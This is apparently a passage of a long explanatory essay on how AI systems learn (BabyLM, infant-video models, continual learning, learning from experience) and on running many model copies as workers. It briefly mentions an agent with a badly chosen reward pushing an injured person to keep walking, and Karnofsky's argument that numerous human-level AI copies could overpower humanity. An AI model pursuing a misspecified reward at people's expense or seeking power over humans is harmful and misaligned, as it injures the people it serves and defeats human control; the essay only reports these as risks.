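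Supporters of scaling can forecast a model's loss much better than its abilities. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when OpenAI's loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks a burst of major advances in pretraining is possible as early as 2027. But when OpenAI published its loss curve, Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on it.

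## Learning like a child: experiments and new designs, 2022 to 2026

A child hears between 2 and 7 million words a year, including speech meant for other people. From these figures Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, estimated that a twelve-year-old has heard 24 to 84 million words. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. Even if one rounds the child's total up to 100 million, the model had

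(1.1 × 10¹³) / 10⁸ = 110,000

times as much language to learn from. A child who heard 7 million words a year would need about 1.6 million years to catch up.

Words are only part of what a child takes in. Yann LeCun has argued that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second to the brain, so a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received around 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, more than the text used to train Llama 3. But one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, and blind children learn to talk without sight. Researchers have tested how much a network can learn from about as much language as a child encounters, and how much it can learn from what a child sees.

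### Grammar from a child's share of text

Each year since 2023, the organisers of the BabyLM challenge have invited researchers to train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. More than half of the text they supplied in the first year was speech, such as conversations and film subtitles, and about 40 percent was intended or suitable for children.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one point, such as "The keys to the house are missing" and "The keys to the house is missing". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Guessing scores 50 percent and people score nearly 90. Some results from the first year follow.

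| Model | Training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' best baseline | 10 million words | 63% |
| Organisers' best baseline | 100 million words | 75% |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 80% |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 85% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 2 trillion tokens | 84% |

ELC-BERT, a transformer from the University of Oslo, won both text-only tracks. It also beat Llama 2 overall, by 74 points to 71 across four groups of tests. Most of that lead came from one group, which checks whether a model prefers rules about sentence structure to superficial ones, such as whether "the" comes before "a". Llama 2 led by 84 to 78 on language understanding, even though it had only examples in its prompt and ELC-BERT got extra training for each task.

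The winners made up for the shortage of text with computation. ELC-BERT made more than 450 passes through its 100 million words, or at least 45 billion words in total, and the smaller version made more than 2,000 passes through its 10 million. A child, by comparison, hears most sentences once. From 2025 the organisers allowed only about ten passes.

ELC-BERT also learned by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides of the gap, which no listener can do while the speaker is in mid-sentence. Models that only predict the next word learn more slowly. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, compared models from several studies and found that GPT-2, trained on 100 million words, scored 75 percent, less than ELC-BERT scored after 10 million words. The best model in their comparison, with 86 percent, was GPT-BERT, which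 was trained on both kinds of prediction and won the 2024 challenge. In *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), models that read in both directions also won all three tracks.

Progress in the 100-million-word track has since been slow. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) used GPT-BERT as the baseline in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, and no new entry in that track beat it on average. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) includes an early snapshot of the 2026 leaderboard, in which the best English BLiMP score is about 81 percent.

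Researchers disagree about how to interpret the scores. Wilcox et al. (2025), who include the challenge's organisers, conclude that a model can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet in a way that resembles human learning. Bazin and colleagues reply that no model has consistently reached human level. They focus mostly on constructions that children master despite rarely hearing them. For example, to turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" and leave the first in place. Small versions of GPT-2 did barely better than chance on such questions, whether trained on 10 million or 50 million words. Children reach adult-like grammar by about age five, after hearing perhaps 50 million words.

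Both conclusions can be true, because models can learn common grammatical patterns from far less text than most people assumed in 2020, but still need more than a child gets to learn the rare ones. Grammar is also the easiest part of the problem. The 2025 organisers tried to replace the extra training for each task with examples in a prompt, as Brown and colleagues had done with GPT-3, and found that models of this size can't learn reliably that way. They cite evidence that the internal mechanism for learning from prompts forms only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 25 times the challenge's limit.

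### Ordered lessons, parents' speech and a teacher

BabyLM was also the largest trial so far of the old idea of teaching simple things first. In 2023, 13 of the 31 teams sorted their training text from easy to hard, using sentence length, word frequency, grammatical complexity or some other measure. Most found no consistent benefit. One team tested a range of curricula with careful controls and won a prize for its negative result. Curricula were again the most popular method in 2025, but the best models again succeeded for other reasons.

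Letting the model influence the order of its training material seems to work better. One of the 2025 winners in the 10-million-word track hid the words it was currently worst at predicting, so that it practised where it made errors. Bazin and colleagues conclude that such methods have a substantial effect, while orders fixed by hand do not reliably help. These methods are closer to the curious robots of Oudeyer and colleagues than to a school syllabus. A network's own errors are a better guide to what is difficult for it than a human teacher's guesses.

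Parents' speech has not proved especially good training material either. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10 million words of conversation between children and their caregivers. It scored 56 percent on BLiMP, a grammar test, against 72 percent for a baseline model. It did better than the baseline at telling a child's real reply from a random one, scoring 64 percent against 58. Other comparisons have had mixed results, and Bazin and colleagues found no consistent pattern. Children may also learn from a parent's voice, gaze and gestures, which a transcript leaves out.

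In one experiment, transcripts of speech to children failed to teach models a habit that toddlers show when they hear a new word. A toddler who sees a dog and an unfamiliar object and hears "Look at the dax" usually assumes that "dax" means the unfamiliar object, because the dog already has a name. Cacioli (2026), in *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, trained 45 small models on the transcripts and tested them for a written equivalent of this habit. None of the nine combinations of model size and training length showed it. After reading that one of two objects was a ball, the models became more likely to call the next object a ball too, probably because parents repeat the names of things so often. Models that learn from speech paired with pictures do develop the habit, so it may depend on having objects to attach the names to.

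A live teacher has helped less than one might expect. In 2025 the BabyLM organisers let entrants use a larger language model as a tutor. The winning team had its model continue a story, and the tutor graded each continuation for coherence, readability and creativity. The model then learned from the grades by reinforcement. It scored 37.6 overall, barely above the tutored baseline's 37.3, while GPT-BERT, trained on text without a tutor, scored 43.5. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, note that no tutored model beat the best text-only ones, and that no entry trained on both pictures and text beat the organisers' own baselines. They dropped the separate tracks for both approaches for 2026. Perhaps these models were too weak to benefit from a teacher. Turing expected teaching by grades to be slow, and a model that can't learn from examples in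 a prompt can't learn much from an explanation.

### Through a child's eyes

In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University published a study in *Science* that used 61 hours of video from a camera on one boy's head, recorded between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1 percent of his waking hours in that period. They trained a network to give matching codes to a video frame and the words spoken at the time, and different codes to frames and words that did not belong together. When tested on 22 everyday words, the network picked the right picture from four options 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. On clean photographs of objects it had not seen before, its score fell to about 35 percent.

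The network had no built-in knowledge of objects or of how people use words, so the study showed that simple association can get a learner some of the way to a first vocabulary. But twenty-two words is a small vocabulary, and the best scores came from pictures of the same home.

The BabyView project soon provided larger recordings, filming several dozen children, most of them under three, with better cameras. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) used only the transcripts, from 20 English-speaking families, to train small language models, some on a single family and others on combinations of families. On a grammar test with a child's vocabulary, the single-family models averaged about 55 percent, and a model trained on all the families scored 67 percent. On a test of everyday knowledge about people, places and physical events, every model scored 50 percent, no better than guessing.

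All 20 families together provided only 2.8 million tokens, less than many children hear in a year, so these models had far less language to learn from than a three-year-old. When Feng and colleagues trained the same kind of model on up to 200 million tokens of invented conversations between parents and children, it improved on all four tests, including the one for world knowledge. Real talk at home may also leave out a lot that a child can see. None of the models did better than a plain count of how often each word occurs at predicting which words children learn first.

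In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two model designs on the pictures and words from 863 hours of BabyView video. On a new test of matching words and sentences to images, where guessing scores 50 percent, one design scored 53.6 percent and the other 50.5. The first design scored 66.5 percent when trained on a similar number of photographs with written captions.

The difference arises mostly because people seldom talk about what a child is looking at. Lin and colleagues measured how much better the real pairs of words and pictures fit than shuffled pairs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Captioned photographs scored 0.92 and the baby videos 0.01. When the researchers mismatched half of the captions, the model's accuracy fell only from 66.5 to 64.6 percent, and with three-quarters mismatched it was still 61.2 percent. So a model can learn despite many mismatched pairs as long as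 some match closely, and the baby videos seem to contain too few close matches for current methods.

Vong's test used common words and frames from the same child's videos, while the new one also includes rare words and grammar, which may explain why the results seem inconsistent. Infants do learn from this kind of experience. Lin and colleagues suggest that to do the same, models would need to follow pointing and gaze, remember what people were talking about a minute ago, and connect words with actions.

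### What one child's videos can teach

Training on vision without words has gone much better. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on 868 hours of video from 34 children, or about three months of one child's waking life. The network receives one complete frame and a tenth of another from less than half a second later, and has to fill in the rest. It can copy colours and textures from the first frame, so it needs the visible patches of the second mainly to work out what has moved.

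The researchers then query the network by changing its input slightly. To find the edges of a cup, they pretend that one small patch of it has moved to the right and have the network predict the next frame. The network moves the rest of the cup too, but not the table, so the parts that move together form the object. To judge distance, they give the network the views from two eyes and compare how far each point shifts. Neither procedure requires labelled examples.

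| Ability | Result |
|---|---|
| Judging which of two points is farther away | More than 90 percent correct |
| Following points as they move | Competitive with systems trained on labelled data |
| Separating objects from their surroundings | Equal to some systems trained on labelled data, below the best one |
| Predicting what happens when a hand pushes, lifts or separates objects | Close to 100 percent in most categories |
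| Remembering that a hidden object still exists | Not tested |
| Knowing what objects are called | Not learned |

The test used for the fourth row is lenient because a prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than the starting picture was. Even so, one of LeCun's video-prediction designs did much worse on it after training on the same baby videos, so the way the network learns matters.

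Aw and colleagues repeated the training with 132 hours of video from a single child, about two weeks of waking life, and the network did about as well on most tasks. It still did about as well when they showed it these videos only once, in the order the child had lived through them, with clips shuffled only within periods of five minutes to a day. By contrast, BabyLM's winners had needed hundreds of passes through shuffled text.

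This is the best evidence so far that a machine can learn basic visual skills from a child-sized amount of experience. However, the researchers built in some structure by hand. They hid most of the second frame and none of the first, and performance dropped a good deal when they hid equal parts of both. They also wrote the procedures for finding objects and judging distance. They compare these procedures to circuits that evolution might have provided and point out that such short programs could fit in a genome. On this account, a child machine could start with a few useful procedures and no stored facts about objects, a compromise between Turing's blank notebook and Good's complicated device.

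### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

An infant also keeps learning for decades, in one continuous life. Neural networks have trouble with this, for two separate reasons.

The older problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning destroys what a network learned earlier. Suppose a network multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results, and both weights start at zero. Task A is to output 2 when both inputs are 1. Training raises the two weights equally until each is 1. Task B is to output 0 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Only the first weight affects that output, so training lowers it to 0. The network now outputs 1 on task A instead of 2.

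Weights of 0 and 2 would have solved both tasks, and the training program would have found them if it had alternated between the tasks. Developers therefore usually mix old examples in with the new ones. This works, but they have to keep the old data and pay to train on it again. The single pass through one child's videos may have avoided the problem because the child's home and family stayed much the same from month to month.

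The second problem is loss of plasticity, in which a network that has learned many things one after another becomes worse at learning new ones. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, published in *Nature* in 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta gave a network thousands of small tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as a breed of dog and a type of boat. The network kept its weights from one task to the next. The researchers tested it only on the current task, so forgetting old ones could not lower its score. It got up to 89 percent right on early tasks but only 77 percent by the 2,000th, about the same as a linear model with no hidden layers.

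The researchers found that many of the network's units had stopped responding to any input, its weights had grown large, and its remaining units had become more alike. A new network starts with small random weights and a great variety of units, but it gradually loses that variety during ordinary training.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a tiny share of the network's units at each step, choosing the least useful ones. The program estimates a unit's usefulness by multiplying the typical size of its output by the total size of the weights that carry that output onward. In a layer of 1,000 units, a replacement rate of one in 10,000 per step means replacing one unit every ten steps. Each new unit gets random incoming weights, and outgoing weights of zero so that it does not disturb the network's answers. The program protects new units from replacement for a while, because it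 would otherwise judge them useless and remove them. A network trained this way kept its accuracy through 5,000 tasks.

The method restores the ability to learn but does not prevent forgetting. It could make forgetting worse, since a unit that stores a rarely needed skill looks useless while that skill is not in use. The experiments also used small networks. Developers of large models have so far added several rounds of further training without seeing such a steep decline, but they have done so in a few long stages rather than thousands of short ones.

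### Learning from experience

Sutton thinks an agent should learn mainly from the results of its own actions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, argue that human data is running out as a source of progress. A model that learns from people's writing also picks up their mistakes. They say that a model trained on the thought of earlier centuries would have explained the physical world through spirits or gods, and that only experiments on the world could have corrected it.

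Silver and Sutton expect future agents to differ from chatbots in four ways. An agent would have one long stream of experience instead of short, separate conversations. It would act through computers, sensors and machines as well as text. Its rewards would come from measurable effects in the world. It would plan by predicting the results of its actions, so it would not need to reason the way people do.

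In one of their examples, a person asks an agent to help them get fitter. The system turns the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps walked, and adjusts that reward if the person is unhappy with the results. They offer DeepMind's AlphaProof as a sign that the approach works. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by trial and error, with a program checking each one. It helped DeepMind's system reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

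The two examples differ in how quickly the agent gets feedback. A proof checker can return millions of results a day, whereas a person's resting heart rate may take weeks to respond to a new exercise plan. An agent that tried one plan a month would have 12 results after a year. This is Cotra's problem of long horizons again. Silver and Sutton can reply that the agent will learn from many people at once and that a good predictive model lets it practise in simulation, but someone first has to build an accurate enough model. A badly chosen reward is also a danger. An agent rewarded for steps walked might persuade someone with an injured knee to keep walking.

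Reinforcement learning on checkable problems, which produced much of the progress after 2024, is a partial version of Silver and Sutton's programme. But a model trained this way begins with human text and stops learning when its developer releases it, whereas Silver and Sutton want it to keep learning after release.

### OaK

In 2025, Sutton proposed OaK ("options and knowledge"), a design for such an agent. An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking until one reaches the door. The agent starts with no knowledge of any particular subject and builds its own concepts by repeating five steps. For a household robot, one round might go as follows.

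1. It constructs a new feature from what it senses, for example "the kettle is hot".
2. It sets itself the task of making that feature true without giving up much of its ordinary reward.
3. By trial and error it learns an option that does this.
4. It learns to predict where the option will leave it and how much reward it will collect on the way.
5. It plans with these predictions.

The advantage comes from the last step. If making tea takes 600 small movements and the robot can choose among ten at each moment, it faces 10⁶⁰⁰ possible sequences. If it plans with ten options, each covering many movements, and needs four in a row, it has only 10,000 plans to compare. The agent keeps the features that prove useful for planning, builds more complex ones from them, and discards the rest. Every part of the agent learns all the time, and the agent adjusts the learning speed of each weight separately.

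OaK is a design, and Sutton says some of its parts do not exist yet. It needs deep networks that can learn continually without forgetting what they have learned or losing the ability to learn, and a reliable way to generate promising new features. The second gap is harder to judge. A robot's camera and motors allow an endless number of features, nearly all of them useless, and the cycle makes no progress if it works on the wrong ones.

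Two companies, Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence, are pursuing learning from experience. Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. The strongest evidence for their approach comes from his earlier work, especially AlphaZero, which in 2017 taught itself chess from only the rules and beat the best existing program after a few hours. During training it played 44 million games against itself, which would take a person playing ten games a day 12,000 years. AlphaZero therefore shows that a machine can master chess without human examples, but not that it can learn from as little experience as a human does.

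### Observation, action and a controller

Dupoux, LeCun and Jitendra Malik agree with Sutton that a machine should keep learning by itself, but they also want it to learn a great deal from watching. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) starts with the example of a toddler with a new toy. The toddler may try things at random, copy another child, follow a parent's instructions or stop and imagine what the toy could do, and switches between these without help. An AI company, by contrast, uses different datasets and training programs for each kind of learning, and its engineers decide when to switch.

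Their design has three parts. System A learns by observation, for example by predicting the next moment of a video. It can take in large amounts of data, but it can't select what to look at next and has trouble telling causes from coincidences. System B learns by acting and observing the results. It can discover causes and new solutions, but it needs a huge number of attempts, especially with a body that has 200 or more ways to move. System M, the controller, selects which data to learn from and when to watch or act, a job engineers now do by hand.

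Systems A and B can make up for each other's weaknesses. If A has already learned to summarise a camera image as a few objects and positions, B has far fewer situations to explore. Dupoux and colleagues cite a program that learned Atari games from such summaries about as well as one given the exact state of the game. System A can also predict the results of an action before B takes it, much as in LeCun's 2022 proposal.

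Nobody knows how to write the controller, so the three researchers propose to find it by a process modelled on evolution. In an inner loop, an agent learns through a simulated lifetime. In an outer loop, a program compares many lifetimes and adjusts the controller and the starting state of the other two systems. This is Turing's plan of improving the child machine between one education and the next, with a program in place of the human experimenter. It could take a great deal of computation. If one lifetime took 10²⁴ FLOP, as in Cotra's lifetime anchor, a thousand lifetimes would take 10²⁷, and evolution used far more than a thousand. Shorter lives and simpler worlds would require less computation, but a controller that works well in a simple world may not work in a more complex setting such as a kitchen.

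Dupoux and colleagues call their proposal a roadmap and have not built the whole system. The baby-video experiments fit the proposal better than they fit Sutton's design, since the network of Aw and colleagues learned a lot about objects without acting on any. The poor results on word meaning suggest a possible use for the proposal's other parts. A model trained on a fixed recording can't look where a parent is pointing, or hold up a toy and wait to hear its name, as a child can.

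### Do large models already keep learning?

Dupoux and colleagues write that AI models learn "essentially *nothing*" after release. Supporters of large language models reply that this is true only of the parameters.

A model can learn a good deal from material in its prompt. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred example sentences for Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials, so by that measure it learned at least as efficiently. It could do so only because it had already been trained on trillions of words in other languages, but that doesn't make it less useful to an employer who needs a translator next week.

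A prompt has limited room, however. A million tokens hold about 750,000 words, about as many as a child hears in six weeks to four and a half months. Agents get around this by writing notes to files and reading them later. An agent that does a firm's accounts can note that one client pays in euros and look this up the next month. Notes work well for facts and instructions, but much less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as recognising a client's handwriting or sensing when a negotiation is going badly. An agent with thousands of notes also has to select the right ones to open.

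Developers handle everything else by retraining. A developer who releases a new model every few months can train it on recent events and lessons from the last version's failures, so the series of models learns even though no single model does. This may be enough for knowledge that thousands of customers share, but it doesn't help with a habit peculiar to one office, which the developer may never hear about and may have no right to use.

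Several groups have tried to let a language model update its own parameters. In 2025 researchers at MIT trained a model to write study notes about a passage and then learn from the notes. When it answered questions without seeing the passage, its accuracy rose from 33.5 to 47 percent. But as it learned from more passages, it gradually forgot the earlier ones. Another MIT group found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on worked examples, because it changes the model's behaviour less for the same gain on the new task.

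Jessy Lin and colleagues, in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), gave a model a large table of memory entries and changed only the entries it used much more for a new fact than for ordinary text. Normal training on a set of new facts lowered the model's score on a test of older general knowledge by 89 percent. The new method lowered it by 11 percent, and the model learned the new facts just as well. Forgetting is therefore at least partly an engineering problem, and the method works with the transformers that companies already use. But the experiment tested learning a set of new facts, not years of work in a changing job, so it doesn't settle whether such a model could keep learning as a person does.

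Companies also have a practical reason to leave parameters alone after release. They test a model before they sell it, and the results are less informative if the model later changes. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that picked up phrases from the people who talked to it. Users taught it racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline within a day.

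## Many copies at work, 2022 to 2026

If a model's parameters stay fixed after release, all its copies are interchangeable, which is a large practical advantage. A company can start another copy whenever it has a free chip.

### How many workers one training run could power

Since each token costs about 6*N* operations in training and 2*N* in use, the computation that trains a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens could instead produce

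6*ND* / 2*N* = 3*D* tokens

The size of the model cancels out, because a larger model costs more to run but also costs more to train by the same factor. If *D* is 20 trillion, a little more than Meta used for Llama 3, the total is 60 trillion tokens. To turn this into labour, suppose a worker produces 10 tokens a second, counting silent thought as well as written words, for 2,000 hours a year. That makes 72 million tokens a year, and

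(6 × 10¹³) / (7.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 830,000 worker-years

If the training run lasted three months, the same chips could keep about 770,000 copies working day and night at that speed.

The sum counts only the tokens a model writes, but an agent also reads files, search results and its own earlier output. In a 2026 programming project described below, the agents read about 14 tokens for every token they wrote. If reading a token took as much computing as writing one, 830,000 worker-years would shrink to about 54,000. The real reduction is usually smaller, because software can store the results of reading a text and reuse them. The sum also leaves out the fact that chips work less efficiently when they produce text than when they train a model. The assumed rate of ten tokens a second matters just as much, because a model that needs ten times as many tokens as a person for the same job provides a tenth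 as many workers. A copy also counts as a worker only in jobs the model can do.

Karnofsky made a similar estimate in 2022 for a machine that could do any job a person can do remotely. His article *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, follows the early end of Cotra's forecast in assuming that training the machine takes 10³⁰ FLOP and running it takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or several hundred million copies for a year each. Karnofsky used this figure to argue that AIs with ordinary human abilities could overpower humanity by their numbers.

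He got 300 million years by assuming that a copy never stops. On the same basis, 60 trillion tokens at ten a second come to 190,000 years. His figure is about 1,700 times as large because he imagined a machine that needs much more compute to train, relative to the compute it needs to run. If human-level AI does need enormous training runs, its developer should therefore be able to run more copies on the day it is finished.

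In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei expects that the resources used to train a very powerful model could run millions of copies of it on the computing clusters projected for about 2027. He thinks each copy would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though slow software or physical processes might limit its speed.

### Faster and cheaper copies

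To write a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. If the parameters take up 100 gigabytes and the chip reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, it can read them all 40 times a second, so a single conversation gets at most 40 tokens a second. Each pass can serve many conversations, so providers group them to save money. They can speed up each conversation by grouping fewer of them or by spreading the model over more chips, but each token then costs more. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, describes a fast mode for Claude that runs 2.5 times as fast for six times the price. Many of the firm's engineers were willing to accept slightly lower quality for the extra speed.

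Special hardware can increase speed much further. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a dinner plate that holds a model's parameters on the chip itself, where it can read them far faster than from separate memory. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller programming model that writes more than 1,000 tokens a second on these chips. At that speed a copy produces a worker-year of tokens in 20 hours.

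The cost of a fixed amount of AI work is also falling quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient algorithms for running models, taken together, cut the computing cost at least fourfold a year. Prices have fallen faster, partly because providers competed. In studies that Genewein and colleagues cite, the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, or 13 on average in another comparison. If computing costs keep falling fourfold a year, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

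This applies to work that today's models can already do. Harder work may need larger models, and Genewein and colleagues note that people in competitive fields such as computer security may have to keep paying for the newest ones. The number of copies a company runs could therefore grow much more slowly than the falling price of older work would suggest.

### Learning from other copies

A new employee may need months to learn a company's files and habits. A copy of an AI agent can skip this, because the operator can duplicate the original's working memory along with its parameters. If an agent spends a day reading a company's code, the operator can start a hundred copies of it the next morning, and none of them will need to read the code again.

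In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped to build the 2012 image-recognition network, pointed out that copies with identical parameters can study different material and then merge what they have learned, a less familiar advantage of copying. Suppose one parameter has the value 0.50. A copy that reads contracts would raise it by 0.04, and one that reads medical records would raise it by 0.02. Both apply the average change and move to 0.53, so each learns from documents that only the other has read. A full set of changes to 100 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, carries 1.6 trillion bits, compared with perhaps a hundred bits in a sentence from one person to another.

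Developers already do this in large training runs, where many groups of chips hold the same parameters, process different text and average their corrections at every step. It works well only if the copies stay almost identical. After long separate training, two networks may store the same skill in different places, and averaging them can damage both. The changes can also conflict. If the second copy's correction had lowered the parameter by 0.04, the two changes would have cancelled out. Copies at work today don't merge what they learn on the job, because their parameters are fixed. They exchange notes, code and records much as people do, but faster.

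### Sixteen programmers and 950 biologists

In February 2026 the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler translates a program into instructions a processor can carry out. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost about $20,000. The copies wrote 140 million tokens, about two worker-years by the measure above, and produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux operating system.

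No agent was in charge. Each one claimed a task by putting a file in a shared folder, so that the others would choose something else. This worked well while the compiler still had hundreds of separate tests to pass. But compiling Linux was one large task, and all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. They made progress again after Carlini had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the Linux files, chosen at random, so that different agents met different bugs in the rest.

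The compiler produced slower programs than GCC does with its optimisations switched off, and towards the end of the project new features often broke old ones. C compilers are also a favourable case, because good tests and a working compiler to compare against already exist. The project is still strong evidence that copies can build a large piece of software together if somebody finds a way to divide the work.

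A database search is easier to divide among many copies. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. That is about 20,000 hours of searching, or ten years of full-time work for one person.

Credit for the discovery is disputed. According to CNN, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it essentially the same finding as unpublished work that his team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes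 do. If people did guide the agents, the case is weaker evidence of AI's scientific judgement, but the agents still did ten years' worth of searching in less than a day.

### One agent against a team

Neither project included a comparison with a single agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They gave single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. In some teams the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In others they debated, reported to a coordinator, or did both.

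| Task | Success of one agent | Worst team, relative change | Best team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Work at a command line | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −39% |

On average, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents. They did best at financial analysis because the work splits naturally. One agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. A single agent went through the sources in turn and ran out of steps. In Minecraft, making a stone wall takes three steps: look up the recipe, move the stone and craft the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the supplies, which every agent could already see. It then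 spent much of its budget on messages.

Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. They also report that errors grew 17-fold in teams whose members worked separately, compared with about fourfold in teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures caused. The share of failed tasks rose by only about 10 to 30 percent.

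The equal budgets make this a fair test of whether to split up a fixed amount of computing. But it doesn't measure how much a company gains by adding computing, which matters most for the argument about copies. The teams had at most four agents, and the newest models dated from 2025. Nobody compared the separate workers' answers either, so they could not benefit from the advantage twenty attempts have over one when someone can recognise the right answer.

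A team can also be made up of specialists. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such teams will beat a single large model, because one set of parameters has to compromise between tasks. If the best value of a parameter is 1 for law and 3 for medicine, a single model might settle on 2 and be slightly wrong in both. But a network with enough parameters can avoid this compromise by learning to recognise the subject and respond differently. Their calculation also assumes that something always sends each task to the right specialist. Most AI teams still consist of one general model with different instructions, and Genewein and colleagues judge that such teams often gain from working in parallel rather than from specialising.

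### Shared mistakes and steps that must wait

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If three reviewers each miss 10 percent of the errors in a program, and their misses are independent, a majority of them will miss only 2.8 percent. If all three miss the same errors, the figure stays at 10 percent, and adding more identical reviewers will not change it. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Trammell (2026) suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, because a network is easier to retrain than a person.

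Coordination becomes harder as a team grows. Sixteen agents form 120 pairs, and a thousand form almost 500,000. A coordinator can replace most of the conversations between pairs, but must then keep up with a thousand reports. In Kim and colleagues' experiments with tiny teams, coordination added 58 to 515 percent to the steps or tokens a single agent needed. Genewein and colleagues think AI organisations may need fewer layers of management than human ones, since one AI manager could communicate directly with every worker.

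Some steps also have to wait for others, so Amdahl's law limits what a large team can gain. Take a project that needs 1,000 hours of work, of which 950 can be shared and 50 have to happen in order. A thousand copies finish in

50 + 950/1,000 ≈ 51 hours

which is about 20 times as fast as one copy. Ten thousand copies would save less than one hour more. If each of the thousand copies worked ten times as fast, however, the project would take about five hours, because speed shortens the steps that happen in order as well. This makes fast hardware valuable even at a much higher price per token. It helps little when the 50 hours consist of waiting for a training run or a chemical reaction.

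Trammell argues that economic models of automated research have neglected this problem. Twice as many workers with twice as many machines can always make twice as many chairs, but two teams that discover the same algorithm achieve no more than one team would. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. Better tools, such as a simulator that lets engineers test many changes at once, can raise the limit, but somebody has to develop them first. Trammell still expects automated research to speed up technology greatly, but he doubts that past growth rates are enough to predict when.

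### Choosing the right experiment

Extra copies could matter most in AI research, because they could make their successors more capable or able to run on less computing power. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes these two improvements. If researchers halve the computing power a model needs, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which works like population growth. A more capable model can take over more kinds of research, but this alone spreads the same computing power over more tasks without increasing the supply of AI labour.

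Having many copies helps less if they choose poor experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well models plan experiments on a problem chosen for them. The model describes an experiment in words, and a separate programming agent, the same one in every run, carries it out and reports the results. The model then plans the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a common AI chip. An example task is to pick the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion, taken from unfiltered web pages in nine languages.

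Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each of the eight tasks. The best human attempt on each task was the baseline. If that attempt took 20 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 10, the model's multiplier was 2.

GPT-4 had a multiplier of 0.03 and o1 had one of 0.07. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it needed less than half as much computing as the best experts. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The best multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

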